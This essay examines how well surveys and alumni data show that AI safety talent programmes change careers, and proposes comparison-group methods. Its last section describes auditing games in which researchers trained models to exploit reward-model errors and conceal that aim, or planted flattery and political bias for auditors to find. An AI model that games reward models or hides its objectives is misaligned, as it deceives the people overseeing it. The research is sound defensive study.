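Asya Bergal's case for movement building starts from the idea that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to do object-level work for life has added almost a whole second career to their own. The argument holds only if organisers can change people's careers on purpose, and much of her evidence that they can comes from the funder's surveys.

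### Whom the funder asked

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the 2020 survey, and 217 did, according to Eli Rose's *Methodology*. Rose, who designed the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, had asked well-connected people in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to suggest names. As a guideline, they were to suggest people for whom they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than see the person barred from the field. Respondents received $200 for a questionnaire that typically took about three hours.

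Open Philanthropy first used open-ended questions, asking respondents to list things since their teens that they thought had increased the good they would do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four most important. They could name a book, a friend or a parent. Later, they rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, authors and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. An influence earned 10 points if it had helped someone a lot, 3 if it had helped and 1 if it had helped slightly, and lost the same amounts for hindering them.

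The answers persuaded the funder that the impact of movement-building efforts was more evenly spread than its staff had thought, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. Staff had considered it plausible that a few efforts did over 100 times as much good as the rest, but the best of the 34 influences scored only about 40 times as many points as the worst. The scoring favours the funder's conclusion, though, because an influence that transformed someone's career could earn at most ten times as many points from that person as one that helped slightly.

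For the 2023 survey, Bergal's team again chose people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to name the four main influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

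| Influence named in 2023 | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course | 5 | 2% |

The 60% partly measures how much of the field the team pays for. If the team started funding every university group tomorrow, more people would name something it funds, although nobody's career would have changed. This is a bigger problem than chance. With 329 people, chance would typically move the figure for university groups by no more than about five percentage points either way.

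The table is also out of date for newer programmes. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so its fellows had little time to become established by 2023. It is now one of the team's biggest grantees. Rose noticed the same delay in 2020. People seemed to take two to four years to go from first hearing about effective altruism to doing work that would lead an adviser to recommend them, and he thought most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. A funder can still learn from results this old, but mainly about programmes that haven't changed much since.

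### How the question changed the answer

Respondents ranked Open Philanthropy first or second, depending on the measure, when they saw the list of influences, but it came only 13th or 15th in their answers to the open questions. Local groups did better on the open questions, where they came first or joint first, than on the list, where they came fourth or seventh. Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, author or group among their four main factors, then ranking a different one above it when they saw the list.

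Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer an easier question, whether they like the organisation. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten, so he couldn't say which answers were more accurate. Memory is a problem either way, because the average respondent had first heard of these ideas in 2015 and was trying to work out five years later which event had mattered. Someone who now works on AI safety has probably told the story of how they got there many times, and may remember it better than what actually happened.

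Respondents also had reason to rate Open Philanthropy highly, because it was a major funder in their field and the survey wasn't anonymous. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking, partly for that reason and partly because respondents may have been giving it credit for organisations it funded. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked at organisations on the list.

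The advisers could suggest only people they had heard of, and movement building is partly a way of becoming known. Suppose 100 researchers came through funded programmes and 100 equally good ones came by other routes, and the advisers know 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Two thirds of the sample will have come through the programmes, although the true share is half. The high response rate doesn't correct this, because the missing people were never invited.

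### The people nobody asked

Bergal concludes from the surveys and individual stories that some easy interventions "reliably" influence careers. But a survey of people who succeeded can't show how reliable a programme is, because it leaves out the participants who didn't succeed. The 82 people who named a university group might have come from groups with 800 members in total, or 80,000.

Doctors have the same problem if they ask only lung cancer patients whether they smoked. They also need to ask similar people who don't have cancer. They can then compare the two groups with an odds ratio:

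$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of people in the field who once belonged to a university group, and $p_0$ is the share among similar people who didn't enter the field. For simplicity, suppose that everyone who belonged to a group named it, so that $p_1$ is 25%, though the true share is presumably higher. The result then depends entirely on $p_0$, which the survey doesn't report.

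| Members among similar people outside the field | Odds ratio | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | Members were much more likely to enter |
| 10% | 3 | Members were about three times as likely to enter |
| 25% | 1 | Membership made no difference |
| 40% | 0.5 | Members were about half as likely to enter |

The last row could occur at a university where almost every student who worries about AI tries the group once. A dull or pushy group there could put off more people than it recruits, and the students who stayed would still name it as a major influence.

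Even an odds ratio of 3 wouldn't prove that the groups work, because interested students are more likely to join. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 students, 400 already care about the risks of AI. Of those 400, 30% join a group and 20% later enter the field. Of the other 1,600, 5% join and 1.25% enter. If joining has no effect, 25 of the 100 people who enter will still have been members, compared with 175 of the 1,900 who don't, which gives an odds ratio of 3.3.

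Respondents know things about their own lives that membership figures leave out, such as who persuaded them to apply for a job. But an important influence may not have changed the outcome. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that one of its career grants and a fellowship at GovAI, a research institute, were very important to his path, but that he probably would have found his way into the work anyway, much more slowly. Someone in his position could honestly name both as top influences. If the grant and fellowship brought a 40-year career forward by two years, they should be credited with closer to two years of work than 40.

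### What MATS learned from its alumni

MATS surveyed its alumni whether or not they had done well, which avoided one weakness of the funder's surveys. Its *Alumni Impact Analysis* reports answers from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it isn't aligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which could mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs.

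Together that is 78%, or 56 people. But only 46% of alumni responded, which implies a total of about 157. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing this work, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. MATS has since looked up where each of its alumni works, which is usually public. In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS says about 80% work directly in AI safety or security. Looking people up largely solves the problem of non-response, but it can't show what alumni would have done without MATS.

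To estimate what would have happened without the programme, MATS relied on alumni's own guesses, as does every programme in the review of 17 that mentions a counterfactual. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme. MATS reports that 78% (presumably of those with a publication) thought it "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. The report combines those two answers, which could mean very different things. If everyone meant one chance in five, MATS was responsible for about 16% of the publications, and if everyone meant four in five, for about 62%. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, so the number of publications is weak evidence of how good the research was. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better.

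Some answers are more convincing because they concern a single, specific event. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He said that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". He is better placed than anyone to know, but that doesn't mean MATS should get all the credit for Apollo.

### Five organisations and one career

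Bergal describes how Hobbhahn came to start Apollo. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he began researching on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He joined MATS in early 2023 and started Apollo afterwards. If he needed the book, the grant and the programme, then the fund, MATS and the person who gave him the book can each truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without them.

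Shah had described this problem in 2016 with an invented person called Alice. She discovers effective altruism through a local group, attends a workshop on reasoning, starts a company because of 80,000 Hours, and signs two pledges run by different organisations. The five organisations each spend $1,000 on her, and together they cause her to do an extra $2,000 of good. If all five were necessary, each can say that it turned $1,000 into $2,000, even though together they spent $5,000 to get $2,000. Shah expected real programmes to do better than this in total, but worse than each would calculate alone.

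Each of the five organisations is right about its counterfactual impact, because the $2,000 would be lost if any one of them were absent. But their claims can't be added together, since they would total $10,000. Splitting the benefit equally would credit each organisation with $400, which is $600 less than it spent.

The same method can also give too little credit. If any one of the five would have been enough to persuade Alice, removing one changes nothing, so each should claim zero, even though there would have been no $2,000 without at least one of them. A funder that supports most of the organisations in a field should therefore ask what they achieved together, as well as what each one added.

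The 2020 survey partly avoided double counting. Almost everyone had four picks, and if someone named coaching from 80,000 Hours, Rose gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. The shares could therefore never add up to more than 100%. About half of the picks clearly related to effective altruism and neighbouring communities, while the rest included "my mom" and a naturally altruistic character. Movement building didn't necessarily cause half of these careers, because a supportive mother and a good university group might both have been essential.

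### Did movement building help to create the AI companies?

Rose warned that his survey was "primarily data about success stories". People who had lost interest or taken a strong dislike to the community were unlikely to be in the sample. Respondents reported few harms, and for all but a few influences, under 10% of the points were negative. MATS asked its alumni directly about negative effects and got some useful criticism. One alum said the programme had made them feel they had no place in AI safety and had slowed their involvement. Someone who left the field after such an experience would have had less reason to reply.

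A much larger possible harm wouldn't appear in any alumni survey. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to get people to take the risks of AI seriously. If that is true, and these companies made dangerous AI arrive sooner, movement building has probably done far more harm than good. The commenter wasn't sure that the companies should count.

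Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it plausible but not obvious that the net effect so far is negative. He replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits equally broadly. The same community has a long public record of worrying about AI before it was fashionable, and people now turn to it to understand what is happening. Habryka thought this might outweigh the harm from the companies' acceleration of AI.

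Bergal largely agreed with Habryka's reasoning and was more confident that the movement had helped. She doubts that the companies sped up AI so much that the world would have had much more useful time without them. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks and understood them less. She also expects new programmes to accelerate AI much less than early ones might have, because AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons.

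That last point is persuasive, but it also implies that movement building has smaller benefits. If AI is now so well known that one more engineer makes little difference to how fast it advances, many people will also start worrying about it without a university group, as many SPAR applicants seem to have done.

Habryka and the commenter are right that the harms and benefits belong in the same calculation, but counting both doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the harms. That depends on how much earlier powerful AI will arrive because of these companies, and on what people would have done with the extra time. Neither Bergal nor Habryka estimated either one.

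Habryka's main complaint was that some movement building undoes the work of the rest. He thinks programmes are likely to do harm if they send people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He is more hopeful about programmes whose participants have reason to help others understand the situation accurately. If he is right, an average over all programmes is not much use to a funder deciding which to expand.

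In the 2020 survey, advisers had given each respondent a confidential weight for the expected value of their career. OpenAI did very well in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they would do. The funder's analysis therefore counted OpenAI as one of the more helpful influences on people's careers, whereas the commenter in 2026 saw its founding as one of movement building's greatest harms. Better memories or a higher response rate wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it depends on what counts as success.

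### How many alumni work on making AI more capable?

The harm is easier to estimate for ordinary careers. Some people who train in AI safety end up making AI systems more powerful (capabilities work). MATS's 2023 reply to this worry, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, argued that an additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5–10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did work that hardly mattered and safety had more easy problems left. A commenter from MATS on Bergal's post now thinks the ratio is closer to 100, though 10 "isn't crazy".

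The result doesn't depend much on that guess. The same commenter says about eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, MATS would do net harm only if a typical capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a typical safety researcher did good.

The ratio looked even better in the alumni survey, where one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities and about 35 had alignment or control jobs. Two more alumni in capabilities work replied too late for the main analysis. Including them would cut the ratio from about 35:1 to 12:1, though MATS points out that this would be misleading because several other alumni also replied late. Still, with numbers this small, a few missing replies can greatly change the apparent harm.

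People can also disagree about whether a job with a safety title counts as safety work. Alumni on safety teams at leading AI companies generally described their work as alignment or control. Another commenter on Bergal's post worried that some alignment research makes today's systems more useful without solving alignment for much more powerful ones, and so mainly speeds up progress. Anyone who believes that would count some of these alumni as working on capabilities rather than safety.

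MATS also argued in 2023 that most of its fellows were already studying machine learning or related subjects and would have worked in AI anyway. If so, it shouldn't take much blame for those who went into capabilities. But it added that its fellows generally came from AI safety and effective altruism communities, so many of them might have gone into safety anyway, and the same reasoning reduces the credit MATS can take for them.

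Finally, a ratio of typical researchers doesn't account for the rare person who matters far more than the rest. If one participant in a thousand founds a major AI company, that person could have a larger effect, good or bad, than everyone else combined, and a survey of 72 people would probably not include them.

### Which errors the surveys can correct

The surveys could have counted against some of the funder's beliefs. If only 5% of respondents in 2023 had named something that Bergal's team funded, her claim that such programmes can change careers would have been harder to defend. Comparisons between similar programmes are more trustworthy than totals, because flattery and faulty memory probably affect all the programmes to a similar degree. In 2020, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to all local groups. Rose suggested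 that there might be room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. This suggestion is useful to a funder, although some of the groups were newer than others, and advisers may have known more people from the four leading universities.

Some of the remaining weaknesses would be easy to fix. An outside organisation could run the survey anonymously and ask the open questions before showing respondents any list. It could also send the same questions to people who left AI safety or never entered it, which would provide the comparison group needed to calculate the odds ratio.

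A better questionnaire wouldn't correct a mistaken idea of success, because the funder uses that idea to choose whom to survey. If the advisers are wrong about which research lowers the risk from AI, the people doing the research they favour will still credit the programmes that led them to it, and the funder will count each of those people as a success.

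## What would comparison groups show, and why are they rare?

Competitive programmes already keep records of the applicants they turn down, who could serve as a comparison group. Suppose 55% of a fellowship's graduates work in AI safety 18 months later. If 50% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the fellowship has probably changed few careers, but if only 10% do, it has changed many.

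### What 17 programmes publish

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, wrote the 2026 review of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, SPAR and AI Safety Camp.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
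| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

LASR Labs, a London research programme, is one of the 17. In advertising its winter 2027 programme, it says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that the programme suits people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year. Many of the alumni were presumably already trying to enter the field, so the 90% may reflect whom LASR selects as much as what it does for them.

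Thomas-Walters noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably did so because its fundraising had largely failed, and that richer programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results.

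So funders may know more than the table suggests. But other programmes can't learn from a private investigation, and outsiders can't tell whether it used a comparison group.

The review quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an allowance for people who didn't reply, and the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after running the bootcamps but before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group yet, but aims to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

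BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 of the 450 people who applied for its 2022 alignment course, and one commenter recalls that AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018. Thomas-Walters was therefore too broad when she wrote that all 17 programmes reject a large majority of applicants, so each has a ready-made comparison group. A programme that takes nearly everyone suitable has few narrowly rejected applicants to track for comparison.

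### Counting before and after

The outside assessment was Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. At the camp, newcomers work in teams on a research project for a few weeks. Arb looked up 101 participants from three of the online camps. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had since published something other than their camp project. Thirteen of them already had research experience in AI or a related field, so Arb counted only the other eight, or 7.9% of the 101, as having plausibly changed direction.

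Arb also surveyed participants. Four of the 24 who replied (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the share of all participants is 1.6%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000.

Arb disclosed that both of its directors were alumni of the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the assessment as a typical example of a researcher for whom the camp was pivotal. But the lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. People apply to a research camp when they are about to try research, so some would have published within a few years anyway. One participant said they got their start in alignment through the camp, but they had just left their job, took the AGI Safety Fundamentals course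 alongside the camp, and then attended MATS twice. Any of the three programmes could count this person as a success.

BlueDot Impact used a similar method for its 2022 course. It worked out from application forms that 18 of the 342 people it accepted were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of them were doing so more or less full-time. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of those 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course. It thinks it helped the other 85 get there sooner or do better work. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

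ChatGPT came out between BlueDot's two measurements, and public interest in AI grew greatly. The 108 applicants who didn't get a place experienced the same change over those two years, and BlueDot had asked for their CVs. If it had looked them up, it could have reliably detected a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two groups. Part of any gap would have been due to the accepted applicants being stronger, but a small gap would still have been informative.

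### People who stayed away from a conference

The closest published example of a study with a comparison group is James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh's (2024) study of EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the conference's committee, surveyed attendees shortly before it and again six months later, and asked people in the Australian community who didn't go the same questions. Seventy-eight people completed both surveys.

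The two groups were different from the start. Attendees had 12.9 friends in the community on average, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had been to nearly twice as many events. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\hat\tau = (\bar Y^{\text{att}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{att}}_{\text{before}}) - (\bar Y^{\text{non}}_{\text{after}} - \bar Y^{\text{non}}_{\text{before}})$$

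Here $\bar Y^{\text{att}}$ is the attendees' average on some measure and $\bar Y^{\text{non}}$ is the non-attendees' average. Any constant difference between the groups cancels out. The remainder is the effect of the conference if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

Of 20 measures, only donations showed a statistically significant effect. Attendees' donations over six months rose by an average of 43 Australian dollars, while non-attendees' fell by $1,263, so the conference seemed to increase donations by $1,306 per person. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe this estimate. Australia's financial year ends in June, when some people make their only donation of the year, and only the first survey covered June. The method assumes that timing affects both groups equally, but it affected them differently because the non-attendees included several large donors. Without three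 of these donors, the effect fell to $341 and was no longer significant.

The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the conference had moved one person in five up a level on a six-level scale (of how recently they had volunteered, for instance), a study of this size would have detected the change only 23% of the time, according to a power analysis another researcher posted in reply. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 people in each group. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought their survey was sensitive enough because it had picked up the initial differences between the groups, but those were much larger than the changes a weekend is likely to cause.

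A member of the team responsible for these conferences welcomed the result, but didn't expect it to change the team's view of how conferences do good. The team hopes a few attendees will find new jobs or collaborators, and the survey was poorly suited to detecting that.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Rejected applicants are usually a better comparison group than a mailing list, because they wanted to join the same programme at the same time. But they are weaker on average than the people who got in. Regression discontinuity, the method Thomas-Walters recommends, deals with this by concentrating on applicants close to the cutoff. Researchers have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator, which also select people competitively. For a fellowship, it would work like this:

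1. The researcher publishes the outcome measure and the plan of analysis before seeing any results. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
2. The programme hands over every applicant's score, along with the cutoff.
3. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in looks up what they are doing now, mostly from public career profiles.
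4. The researcher fits a line relating outcomes to scores for people just below the cutoff, and another for people just above it.
5. The vertical gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect.

In symbols, the researcher estimates

$$Y = a + \tau D + b(X-c) + d\,D(X-c) + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person works in AI safety and 0 if not, $X$ is the score, $c$ is the cutoff, $D$ is 1 for people the programme admitted and 0 for the rest, and $\varepsilon$ is everything the score and admission don't explain. The slope below the cutoff is $b$, the slope above it is $b + d$, and the gap is $\tau$.

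Suppose the cutoff is 70 points. Among rejected applicants, the share in safety jobs rises steadily from 30% at 60 points to 40% just below 70. Among those admitted, it rises from 55% at 70 points to 65% at 80. If scores are evenly spread, the averages for the two groups are 35% and 60%, so simply comparing them would put the fellowship's effect at 25 percentage points. But the gap at the cutoff is only 15 percentage points, and the other 10 arise because people with higher scores tend to do better anyway.

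The method assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. Noisy scores make this more plausible, because someone with 71 points is then hardly more able than someone with 69. The assumption would be false if staff raised the scores of applicants they favoured to get them past the cutoff.

Rejection can also change what the comparison group does. If near-miss applicants get discouraged and give up, comparing them with fellows will make the fellowship look better than it is, because they might have carried on if the fellowship had never existed. If they join another fellowship instead, the comparison will measure only how much better the first fellowship is than the other.

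Real cutoffs are often less clear. MATS says that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 600 reached the final stage on their scores. Mentors then ranked the people who had applied to work with them, leading to about 120 offers. Some applicants below the cutoff also advanced by other routes, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*

Crossing that cutoff therefore raises an applicant's chance of a place only slightly. If it raises that chance by 10 percentage points, and a place raises the chance of a safety job by 15, the share of applicants in safety jobs will jump by only 1.5 points at the cutoff. A study would need 100 times as many people to detect a 1.5-point effect as to detect a 15-point one.

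The mentors' rankings look more useful. A researcher could compare the lowest-ranked person each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked person that mentor turned down. With about 100 mentors, that would give up to 100 pairs per cohort.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that a programme really does raise the share of people in safety jobs from 40% to 55%. In a simple randomised trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is

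$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \approx 173$$

where $p_1$ is 0.55, $p_0$ is 0.40 and $\bar p$ is their average.

Regression discontinuity needs more people because it estimates each line at its end, where the estimate of its height is least precise. If scores are evenly spread, the variance of the estimated gap is four times that of a simple difference between averages. The study therefore needs four times as many people, or about 690 on each side of the cutoff. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time. Even MATS would need six cohorts in which every fellow had scored close to the cutoff.

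That is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data. Each would express scores as distances from its own cutoff, and all would define a safety job the same way. If Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 is right, about three in ten of them would need to have been near a cutoff. The result would be an average, so a funder couldn't use it to decide which fellowship to expand, but it could show whether fellowships of this kind change careers at all.

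A cheaper option is to compare the people who just got in with those who just missed, without fitting lines. This will usually overstate the programme's effect, so a disappointing result would be more convincing. ML4Good could probably do it alone. It runs around 12 bootcamps a year, interviewing about 40 people and accepting about 20 for each, so each group would have roughly 240 people. Paying 346 people $50 each to fill in a questionnaire would cost $17,300. That is less than the $20,000 to $25,000 that one extra MATS fellow costs, going by a comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*.

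A lottery among borderline applicants would avoid the bias. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest identifying about 60 such applicants to a large conference and admitting half of them at random. One lottery of that size could reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 40% to 75%, but pooling six would give 180 people per group.

### Can MATS afford to wait?

When a commenter suggested randomising one round of MATS admissions, Kidd gave several reasons not to. He thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities in all areas, so every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and MATS might lose mentors if it assigned them people they didn't want. Strong mentors are scarcer than strong fellows. MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and leading roles at existing ones, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

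These are good reasons not to randomise a mentor's top choices, but they apply much less to studying past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because no mentor would have to accept anyone different. The delay also matters less, since everyone who applied before April 2025 has already passed the 18-month mark.

But the older data are harder to use than she suggests. Summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed applications centrally. Before that, each mentor's research stream reviewed its own applicants, so a study of earlier cohorts would have to rely on whatever rankings or scores the streams kept.

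Kidd also objects that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety sooner, not to convert people who would never have entered the field. In a comment on Arb Research's assessment, MATS explained that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. Without MATS, a junior researcher might apply for a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

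If a program mainly helps people start safety jobs sooner, the share in such jobs after 18 months is a poor measure of its effect, because someone who starts after 3 months counts the same as someone who starts after 17. Thomas-Walters replied that speed is easy to study, since the date of a first job is usually public. If the time to a first job has a standard deviation of 12 months, a simple trial with about 63 people per group could detect a six-month head start. Researchers would also have to account for people who never find a job in the field.

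Kidd also questioned how useful the results would be. He thought they might help people compare fellowships with other ways of spending money, or lead MATS staff to work on something better. Even a small chance of either outcome could justify a study. Suppose a study costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of persuading a funder to move $5 million to programmes that do twice as much good per dollar. The expected gain is equivalent to $250,000 of extra funding.

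A funder could pay for a comparison group, but so far none seems to have made one a condition of its grants. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering an internal project to set clearer standards for how grantees track their outcomes. Programmes also need fresh consent from applicants, or a documented legal justification, before using selection scores for research. A checkbox on the application form would solve this for future cohorts. Kairos is already building a database that participants and job applicants can agree to join.

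Kidd thinks that a capable independent evaluator would be better than a funder's own staff, but that people with the necessary AI safety expertise are hard to hire. A study needs such people to judge whether somebody's research is useful, but not to look up who has a job.

### Would the study miss the people who matter most?

Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp for 15 people is mostly for the best three, who may do more good than the other 12 combined. A study of the admissions cutoff would compare the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, not one of the top three with an equally good person who didn't attend.

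Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff. She may be right, but an outstanding applicant may also gain more from the same introduction to a mentor or co-founder. A study at the cutoff can't settle this. It can help MATS decide whether to take 130 fellows instead of 120, but it is much weaker evidence about whether MATS should exist.

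The mentors' rankings could partly solve the problem. Many mentors take only one or two fellows, so they turn down some of their second and third choices from a very competitive pool. We would therefore learn more about strong applicants by comparing these people with those the mentors accepted than by comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff of 600. But when a mentor strongly prefers one applicant to the next, the two aren't as similar as people with 69 and 71 points.

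Effects on rare successes are hard to detect even with a comparison group. Suppose one person in fifty goes on to do exceptional work, and a programme doubles this to two in fifty. A randomised trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and a regression discontinuity design would need about four times as many. Measuring the value of people's work would be harder still. One commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guessed that even among very sharp people, impact may vary by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, a single person could determine which group had more impact.

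A comparison group can show whether a programme changes ordinary careers, but probably not whether it produces more exceptional ones. Funders will still have to investigate exceptional careers case by case.

### Would someone equally good have taken the job?

Even if a programme gets someone a job, AI safety gains little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters found nothing on this in any of the 17 programmes' publications. The closest was a remark by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

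A study that compares fellows with rejected applicants could show a benefit even if the fellowship added no one to the field. Imagine that 100 fellows and 100 near-miss applicants compete for 95 jobs in AI safety. Without the fellowship, about 47 or 48 people from each group would get one. With it, 55 fellows and 40 near-miss applicants do. The study finds a gap of 15 percentage points, but the number of people working in AI safety hasn't changed, because some fellows took jobs that near-miss applicants would otherwise have gotten.

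Whether this happens depends on how scarce suitable people are, and the evidence on that is mixed. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for one position, and a hiring manager elsewhere routinely finds at least 20 people per round who seem ready for the next stage. Yet some positions stay open for months. Employers may be too cautious, or the applicants may lack something that doesn't show on a CV. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

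A placement can still have value when someone else would have filled the job. The new hire may be better than the runner-up, or may start months earlier. The runner-up may also take another safety job, displacing someone else in turn. A commenter on Arb Research's assessment made a similar point about grants. If a new researcher proposes the best project a funder has seen, the funder drops the project that only just qualified for money, not the second-best one. Likewise, if the number of jobs is fixed, a strong newcomer may eventually displace the weakest person in the field, and the gain is the difference between those two people.

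Programmes can also save employers time by screening applicants, even if they don't change who enters the field. The easiest way to measure both effects is to ask employers. When an organisation hires a programme's graduate, the hiring manager usually remembers who came second and whether they would have offered that person the job. Thomas-Walters suggests asking then, which would take one question.

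Founders are a partial exception, because they create jobs instead of filling them. Apollo Research's founders didn't take jobs that other applicants would have filled. But the organisation needed money and experienced staff, and some of those might otherwise have gone to other safety organisations.

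## Which alignment research gets fast feedback?

The last premise of the feedback-loop argument is that object-level work gets better feedback than movement building. Alignment researchers have one large advantage here, which is that they can copy an AI model, train only one copy, and put the same questions to both that afternoon. The unchanged copy shows how the model would have answered without the training. A fellowship can't both admit and reject the same applicant, so it has to find similar people for comparison.

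Only some alignment research can get fast feedback. Some researchers run experiments on current models, changing a model's training to see how its behaviour changes. Others try to explain why a model behaves as it does (interpretability), often by examining the numbers it computes internally (its activations). Others design evaluations to test how a model behaves in situations that matter for safety. And some do conceptual or mathematical work, for instance on how people could supervise a system more capable than they are.

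### Planting a flaw and asking people to find it

When a safety team checks a model for hidden aims and finds none, it can't tell whether the model has none or the team missed one. An auditing game removes this ambiguity because one group of researchers plants a flaw and another looks for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and to keep that aim secret. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

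The researchers knew what the flaw was, but three successes out of four is still a noisy result, compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game with people is hard, since nobody can play again after learning the answer and few people have the expertise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that take the auditors' place and start each game afresh. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and often failed because it had fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on other games.

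*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and another AI judged whether any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

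Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had the models continue many varied pieces of text, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the models more honest lowered it to 22.3%, partly because they admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued these false confessions. A movement builder would struggle to discover that a sensible idea had made results worse.

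The success rate also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. The researchers don't know which type produces flaws most like those that future models might have, so they recommend testing tools on many types.

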